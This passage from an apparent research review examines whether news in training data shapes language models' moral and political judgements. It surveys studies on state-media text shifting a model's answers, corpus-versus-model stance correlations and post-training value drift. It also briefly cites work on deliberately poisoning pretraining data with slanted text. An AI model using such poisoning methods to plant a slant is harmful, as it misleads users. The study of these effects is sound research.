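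Chu and colleagues then controlled for each audience's age, education, race and sex, and for the share who said they followed coronavirus news very closely. With these controls, the score no longer predicted answers by itself, but the score multiplied by attention did. If a is the share of the audience that followed the news very closely, then raising the score by one changed the predicted share by

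0.523a − 0.204

This is zero when a is 0.39. Taken literally, that means training on an outlet's news helped predict its audience's answers only if more than about 39% of that audience followed the news very closely. The exact threshold is unreliable because both coefficients have wide margins of error. We also can't learn much about the separate effects of age, education and the rest from only four audiences.

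The second test used 24 months of a monthly University of Michigan survey of consumer confidence, from 2019 and 2020. The overall correlation was only 0.10, but the correlation varied greatly between types of question.

| Subject of the question | About the past | About the future |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent's own life | −0.27 | 0.13 |
| The country or local area | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The news-trained copies were much better at predicting what people thought about business conditions than about their own finances. Chu and colleagues offer the natural explanation that people judge their own circumstances from experience and the wider economy partly from the news. The same may be true of morality, in which case news would be a poor guide to people's views on how friends and colleagues treat one another, because they have seen that for themselves. But these questions were about money, and nobody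 has shown that moral judgements follow the same pattern.

### Do newspapers follow their readers, or readers their newspapers?

One explanation for the match in the pandemic data is that news reflects its audience's opinions, since outlets and their audiences tend to share values. A copy of the model trained on Fox News would then resemble Fox's viewers because the text already contained their views. The other explanation is that people take their opinions from the news, and the model learned from the same news.

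The match was closer for audiences that paid more attention to the news, and closer for the coronavirus than for the economy, which suggests that people were learning from the news. In early 2020 hardly anybody had a settled opinion about the coronavirus, so the news could influence people more easily. But people who follow an outlet closely may have agreed with it from the start, and the news and its audience were also responding to the same events. Chu and colleagues stress that they did not measure causes, and cultivation researchers had the same difficulty with television viewers.

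Under either explanation, training on news moved the model's answers towards those of a real audience. That counts against the crudest version of the hypothesis, in which journalism moves a model towards standards that nobody holds. It is less informative about public morality, because one outlet's audience isn't the public and the survey questions were mostly about facts and expectations, such as whether the virus was a major threat. A model could predict those answers well and still judge a neighbour who broke the lockdown rules much more harshly than the same people would.

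### State-controlled media

If training on news can change a model's judgements, the change should be easiest to see where a government scripts the news, because many outlets there publish the same judgement in nearly the same words. In a country with a free press, newspapers disagree with one another, which may dilute the effect of any one editorial line.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first searched CulturaX, a public corpus made from copies of Common Crawl, for text from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese documents shared long passages with those articles, 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

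These figures are relevant to premise 3 in two ways. First, text that is rare in a corpus as a whole can be common on one subject. Second, only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because other sites had copied the wording, so an audit that counted only newspapers' own pages would have missed most of the matching documents.

State media make up an even larger share of web text in some smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state media articles, found that they supplied up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Among state media pages in English-language crawls, the share from outlets whose editorial line the state controlled rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

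Waight and colleagues then ran a training experiment with Llama 2, a model from 2023 with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They trained copies on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length.

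Each copy then received a short round of post-training in English so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had received only the post-training. If the extra documents had made no difference, the copy trained on them would have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Training on unscripted state news or web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes. The copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy, and the copy trained on unscripted state news answered that it is a hybrid system, not an autocracy.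 Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1.

Commercial models gave answers consistent with this. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75% of the time on questions about China, compared with 53% on other questions. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single one of their studies is decisive, since Chinese writers might, for instance, be more favourable to China even without state control.

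The training experiment is the strongest evidence here that a model can adopt a judgement from news reports. It also gives some support to premise 5, because the effect survived post-training. However, that post-training was far shorter than a commercial developer's and did not try to correct the slant.

The scripted and unscripted articles covered similar topics in the same years, so the difference between them comes mainly from how they treated events rather than which events they covered. This result fits the evaluation route but doesn't test the choice of events, where news values mostly operate.

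Ordinary journalism also lacks some of the traits that help state media influence models. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a great deal of one kind of text, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. English-language newspapers meet at most the first condition. They share a preference for conflict and surprise but seldom state it as a principle, so a model would have to infer it from thousands of differently worded stories.

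All of this can happen even if no government is thinking about language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines the related danger of people deliberately planting slanted text in pretraining data.

### Why further training differs from ordinary pretraining

All the news experiments in this section added the news at the end of training. Text seen late in training tends to influence a model more than text seen early, partly because learning new material can overwrite old material. Waight and colleagues give this as a reason to treat their experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, not as an estimate of what happens in commercial models.

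Concentration may matter even more than order. Suppose a model's score on some moral question would be v if it learned only from news and u if it learned only from everything else. If the model simply averages its sources and news makes up a share f of the corpus, its score will be

fv + (1 − f)u

so news moves it away from u by f(v − u). Further training on nothing but news can move it by up to v − u. If f is 4%, that is 25 times as far. Real models don't average so neatly, and on a subject that mostly newspapers cover, f would be much higher than 4%. Even so, an effect that is clear after a concentrated dose of news could be too small to notice in an ordinary model.

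Further training on news alone also removes the contrast between news and other writing. In ordinary pretraining, a model sees court reports alongside recipes, novels and letters to advice columns. To predict them all, it has to learn which judgements go with which kinds of text, so it can limit a tabloid's outrage to tabloid text. When every document is a news article, that distinction no longer improves its predictions, and the tone and judgements of news may spread to everything it writes, even if ordinary pretraining would not have had that effect.

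Further training on news may also produce something that only looks like a norm. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are not assistants, so when a copy of BERT trained on Fox News fills a gap with "unnecessary", it may only be predicting what Fox News would print there. Waight and colleagues turned their copies into assistants, which makes their result harder to dismiss as imitation. But they asked those assistants about a government, not about how people should treat each other.

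Choosing a comparison text is also difficult when testing journalism as a genre, because the corpora would differ in many other ways, as they did in the Moral Choice Machine experiment. Researchers could reduce this problem by collecting newspaper reports and official minutes of the same events, such as a year of disputes in parish councils. They could mix each set into a large amount of ordinary text before training, so that neither copy of the model was trained on only one genre. Both copies would learn about the same councils, but the copy trained on newspaper reports would learn about them mainly through the meetings that reporters thought worth attending.

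## Whether finished models follow their training text or the public

The experiments on further training provide little evidence about premise 5, that a slant from journalism survives a commercial developer's full post-training. Two studies compare finished models with the kind of text they were trained on, and one also compares the models with a survey of the public.

### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

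The US Supreme Court often rules on questions that are partly moral, such as whether an employer may fire somebody for being gay. Political scientists asked Americans about 32 of its cases, and 1,500 to 2,158 people answered each question. Xu and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to eight language models in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*

Each question describes both sides of a dispute and offers two answers. In a case about religious gatherings during the pandemic, 53.6% of respondents agreed with the Court that states could not ban them (77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats). Each model answered every question 30 times, with the question worded six different ways. Its score was the share of its answers that agreed with the Court.

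To score the training text, Xu and colleagues searched five public corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile) for documents containing keywords about each case. For a case about executions, the keywords were "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the parties' names, Baze and Rees. They kept documents of up to about 4,000 words. One of the eight models, Llama-3-70B, then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly for it) or marked it as unrelated. They used the average rating as the corpus's position on the case.

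| What the Court decided | Public agreeing | Average rating of documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Employers may not fire people for being gay | 83.3% | 4.75 |
| Lethal injection is constitutional | 78.8% | 2.25 |
| A judge may sentence a juvenile to life without a special finding | 29.4% | 4.01 |
| A state prosecutor may seek President Trump's financial records | 61.3% | 1.51 |

On lethal injection, the documents leaned against a decision that nearly four in five people supported. But some of the ratings look wrong. The average of 1.51 on Trump's financial records would mean that web text overwhelmingly favored Trump, which is hard to believe. On a sample of documents, the ratings correlated at 0.68 with those of human readers. But random errors usually weaken a correlation, so they are unlikely to have produced the main result.

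That result is clearest for two versions of OLMo, the only models in the study known to have trained on exactly one of these corpora. OLMo-Instruct's answers correlated at 0.63 with the positions in Dolma, its training corpus, and OLMo-SFT's at 0.57. Neither version's answers correlated significantly with surveyed opinion, nor did most other models' answers. But with only 32 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest match with the public.

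Two models were exceptions. T0, an older model, correlated significantly with the public and with none of the corpora. A further test showed that it was closer to the public than to the Court's own votes, but did not show that it was closer to the public than to any corpus. Llama-3-70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, which stood in for its undisclosed training text, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

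Every model except T0 and the multilingual BLOOMZ correlated with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, regardless of which of these corpora it had trained on. The three corpora lean in similar directions, so the study shows that most of these models resemble English web text more clearly than they resemble the public, but not that each model took its views from its own corpus. The surveys date from 2010, 2020 and 2021, and Xu and colleagues collected at least GPT-4o's answers in late 2024, so public opinion may have changed in between.

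Searches for the parties' names probably returned a lot of news and legal commentary. Xu and colleagues did not separate these from other documents, so the study can't show whether newspapers had more influence than blogs or campaign websites.

### Political text in six datasets

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) audited the training data more broadly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* The version revised in 2026 covers between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, excluding code and mathematics. Two language models labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and the neutral label included anything that wasn't about politics.

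| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
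| Preference comparisons | Post-training Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.46% of the post-training documents were left- or right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. In a test on news articles, the labelling missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

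Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance by looking at which news outlets the documents came from. Based on human readers' ratings of their articles, 74 of 94 popular American news sites counted as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. The left-leaning sites supplied between 80% and 86% of the matching documents in the three datasets that record web addresses. Ceron and colleagues describe this check as independent of their classifier, but it included only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right. Also, 79% of the listed sites were left-leaning, so a left-leaning share of around 80% is roughly to be expected if all the sites supplied equal amounts.

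The same figures are more useful for judging premise 3. Slanted documents from these 94 sites made up 1.29% of Dolma 3 and 1.56% of RefinedWeb. They accounted for about a fifth of the slanted documents in Dolma 3 and a third of those in RefinedWeb, but only about 2% of those in Dolmino 3. News sites can therefore supply a much larger share of a corpus's political argument than of its total text. However, some of these documents must be opinion columns rather than reports.

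To measure the models' positions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. One says that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model gave up to 2,160 answers per statement, and the statements covered eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For the datasets, another language model counted the documents that supported each policy (S) and those that opposed it (O), which gave

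stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a stance of 0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Across the eight issues, models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. The correlation was weakest for Pythia, at 0.66, which was not statistically significant. With so few issues, the estimates are imprecise, and the correlation for Falcon 2 could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.46 and 0.98. The four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would match another developer's corpus almost as well as its own.

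Crime reporting should matter most on the issue of law and order. If it taught models to side with the police, both the text and the models would probably favour tougher policing. In RefinedWeb, 705 documents favoured it and 919 opposed it, and most of the models hardly leaned either way. However, the stance labels were least precise on this issue, and not all of these documents were news.

Both studies used language models to judge the documents. If the judging model has the same bias as the model under test, that bias may affect its ratings and make the match between the tested model and the text look closer than it is. The checks against human readers lessen this concern but do not eliminate it.

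Neither study changed any training data, so both show only an association. They also measured political views more than moral ones. Whether childcare should be free is partly a moral question, but a model's answer to it tells us little about how the model judges a friend who breaks a promise.

### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose a survey and a model both rate four acts from 0 (not wrong) to 10 (extremely wrong). These scores are invented.

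| Act | Public | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise to a friend | 3 | 5 |
| Dodging a train fare | 4 | 6 |
| Lying on a job application | 6 | 8 |
| Taking a bribe | 8 | 10 |

As with the neighbourhood safety ratings, the correlation takes no account of a difference in level. It is exactly 1, yet the model is two points harsher about everything. The average difference would reveal the gap:

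(1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − pᵢ) = 2

where mᵢ and pᵢ are the model's and the public's scores for act i, and n is the number of acts.

Reports full of blame might shift all of a model's answers by the same amount, and researchers who looked only at correlations would miss the shift. They could also miss a close match with the public, because if the public's answers barely vary from question to question, a model could be within a few points of them every time and still show no correlation.

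### Everyday moral judgements

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, measured differences in level by asking 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 one-sentence scenes, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). In one scene a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam, and in another an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Scenes like these test how models judge ordinary conduct that newspapers rarely report.

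The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. On average, they were harsher than people about harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and disgusting or degrading acts. The largest gap was on loyalty. Most developers' larger, more capable models were further from the human ratings than their smaller ones.

This does not look like an effect of news values. News gives so much weight to authority and officials that one might expect a model that learned its norms from news to rate disobedience more harshly than the public does, but these models rated it less harshly. There is also no obvious reason why larger models would be trained on a greater share of news than smaller ones.

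Post-training is a more likely explanation. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train for, and that all developers try to prevent toxic output, which could make models stricter about harm. But the study compared only finished models, so it can't show when the differences arose.

The human ratings are also a weaker baseline than they seem. The raters came from an online panel, were aged 18 to 40, and included equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, though Kirgis describes the sample as nationally representative. Only about 30 people rated each scene. Older adults might well be stricter about obedience. If so, the models are even further from the public than the study suggests.

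A much larger study, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), compared models with 25,422 people in 90 societies who had rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, such as flirting, would be in each of ten situations. Its main finding was that models understate how much everyday norms differ between cultures, so a model can be close to the norms of one society and far from those of another. The sample was again not representative, since on average 70% of the participants in each society were students.

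*EvalMORAAL* (2025) uses national surveys instead, including Pew Research Center's 2013 questions on eight behaviours in 39 countries. It scores each answer as +1 for acceptable, −1 for unacceptable and 0 for "not a moral issue", then averages the answers for each country. A country gets 0 if its people are evenly split between approval and condemnation, or if they all say the behaviour is not a moral issue. A model that gives neutral answers could therefore seem to match an evenly divided public.

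In another kind of test, models predict survey results. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for example, models estimated how justifiable adults in Argentina in 2017 considered homosexuality, on a ten-point scale. The models predicted differences between countries better than changes over time. Such scores measure how well a model knows the public's norms rather than whether it has adopted them.

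Post-training doesn't necessarily bring a model's moral tone closer to people's. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (2024), He, Guo and colleagues had 36 models write tweets about Covid-19 and abortion, then compared their emotions and moral concerns with those in real tweets by liberals and conservatives. Nearly all the models were further from both groups than the two groups were from each other. Models trained to follow instructions were generally no closer than base models. All of these models are now old, and the comparison covers only Twitter users.

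### When post-training changes a model's values

Xu and colleagues also looked for a link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data but found none. Ceron and colleagues, in contrast, found correlations of 0.96 for Olmo 3's example answers and 0.93 for its preference comparisons.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one post-training dataset and 10 in the other. With ten cases, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant. The high correlations in the newer study are hard to interpret because the post-training data leaned the same way as the pretraining data on all eight issues, and the base model already had correlations of 0.91 and 0.92 with its own pretraining data. A model that learned nothing about politics in post-training would still have matched the post-training data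 well.

To find out when a model's positions change, researchers have to test it repeatedly during training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and another model classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

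Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. The researchers used two sets of examples. WildChat consists of real conversations with an older version of ChatGPT, and 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers that a language model wrote, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive. Training on WildChat raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

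Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also picked up positions on immigration from them. Earlier assistants wrote many of the examples, so a finished model's moral tone may come more from another company's chatbot than from any newspaper.

The next stage of post-training uses pairs of better and worse answers. In two popular datasets, the answers in a pair usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that training on such pairs barely changes a model's values. Their figures are less clear-cut, because support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with one training method and 0.27 with another.

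They then wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Rewarding the supportive answers with direct preference optimisation raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. With another method, which penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, the change was close to zero. So developers can deliberately change a model's positions at this stage, but the result depends on both the data and the method.

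Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported a similar result for safety in 2026. They took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and added only supervised fine-tuning. On most tests of safety-related behaviour, these versions performed much like the released models. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families, and they did not test moral opinions. The result also does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, because both versions had gone through both stages.

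Reward models provide more direct support for premise 5. Developers train these programs on people's preferences, then use them to score an assistant's answers. They usually build them from a base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Llama models tended to favour words about agency, such as achievement and control, while those built from Gemma models favoured words about communion, such as affection and belonging. Training on more preferences reduced the difference, but in one type of reward model a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences.

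A slant from pretraining could therefore remain in the program that decides which answers to reward, even if the assistant's own examples were balanced. The study does not show which part of the pretraining text caused the difference between the two model families, and it offers no evidence that implicates journalism in particular.

Whether a slant survives post-training may depend on the subject. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on varying mixtures of data and measured their preferences on questions about party, education and religion. For a Qwen model, the average strength of these preferences was about 30 to 35 on the study's scale when the training had covered the questions, and 9 to 20 when it had not. Post-training examples are likely to cover lying and theft, and much less likely to cover a parish clerk who exceeds her powers. News norms would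 be most likely to survive on subjects like the clerk's, where newspapers may also supply most of the relevant pretraining text.

No study has followed any of the supposed effects of news values, such as greater acceptance of public accusations, from pretraining through to a finished assistant. Researchers could do this without training a large model from scratch. They could take the base models from an experiment in further training on news, put each through the full post-training of an open model such as Olmo 3, and ask the same moral questions before and after.

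### Principles that people write down

Developers also give models values that come from neither news nor surveys. Anthropic does this through its constitution for Claude, and OpenAI through its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Company employees write these documents and can draw on philosophy, law, experience with earlier models and the company's own interests. Some of the principles, such as honesty, may be popular, but the companies did not choose them on the basis of polls.

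A written principle has no effect until a developer turns it into training data. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft in light of a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and those choices serve as preference data. The method can produce many more examples than people could write, and those examples can contain the strong contrasts in values that ordinary preference data lacks.

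If this works, it counts against premise 5. Suppose a base model has learned from newspapers to respond to a colleague's mistake with a public accusation. Applying a principle about treating people with care to thousands of workplace examples could easily reverse that habit.

However, principles are short and need interpretation. A model following a principle of minimising harm still has to judge whether naming the colleague in a meeting counts as harm, and its pretraining will influence that judgement. If its training text mostly covers mistakes that ended in scandal, it may overestimate the danger of handling one quietly and underestimate how often quiet talks work. Reporting bias could therefore change a model's advice even if the principle is sound and the model never adopted news values as norms.

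A developer's principles can also cause a gap between a model and the public that is unrelated to journalism. The leniency about disloyalty in Kirgis's results may be an example, if it comes from training for honesty. Anyone who finds an assistant disagreeing with a survey should therefore check whether the developer intended the disagreement before blaming the training text.

### Possible remedies

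A developer could try to reduce the influence of news values by sampling less news, or more of other genres, for pretraining. The effect would probably be slight, because news articles are already a small part of filtered English corpora. If a model averaged its sources, cutting news from 4% of the text to 2% would shift it by only 2% of the distance between what it would learn from news alone and what it would learn from everything else. Ceron and colleagues also found that pretraining datasets with quite different sources and filters leaned the same way on all eight policy issues, though some leaned more strongly than others. Coarse changes to a mixture may therefore leave a corpus's general leaning intact.

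Reweighting the text within a subject is more promising than cutting news everywhere, which would remove much of what a model knows about public affairs. For local government, a developer could add ordinary council minutes, so that a model read about hundreds of dull meetings for each one that ended in shouting. This would correct its picture of what usually happens. But every substitute has a slant. Minutes leave out most of what people felt, and advice forums attract people who are already in a quarrel.

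Labelling sources would show the model where each document came from without changing the mix of training data. In 2025 Tianyu Gao and colleagues tried a version of this, placing each document's web address before its text for most of pretraining and leaving the addresses out at the end. Their models matched the performance of models trained without addresses on standard tests, using about a third less data. Adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt also made harmful output less likely, which suggests that the model had linked a style of writing to its source.

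A model trained this way might be less likely to carry a tabloid's outrage into its own answers. Nobody appears to have tested this on moral judgements, and there are reasons to doubt it. Ashkinaze's experiments showed that models can rate a source's reliability and still almost ignore it when they use the source's claims. A web address also can't distinguish a news report from an editorial on the same site, so genre labels would probably help more. An assistant usually answers without any label, so its developer would still have to decide in post-training what voice the assistant should have.

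Training on the public's answers is the most direct way to narrow the gap between a model and public morality. A developer could reward a model for giving each answer to a survey question as often as the public does, or for describing how opinion is divided. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reports weaker preferences on questions the training didn't cover, which suggests that such training would carry over only partly to matters the survey left out. It would also teach the model whatever the majority gets wrong.

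Deliberative input might transfer better, because people supply principles instead of verdicts. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The resulting document shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's constitution at the time. A model trained on the public's version did about as well on language and mathematics as one trained on the company's, and showed less social bias on a standard test. The experiment did not measure whether the model's moral judgements moved closer to those of a representative sample.

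Training on survey answers would also make the problem harder to detect. A model could learn the right responses to Gallup's 20 behaviours while keeping norms from the news on questions no pollster asks. Developers who use this remedy should keep some survey questions out of training and test the model on them, along with new questions about private conduct, such as whether to raise a friend's unpaid debt in front of others.
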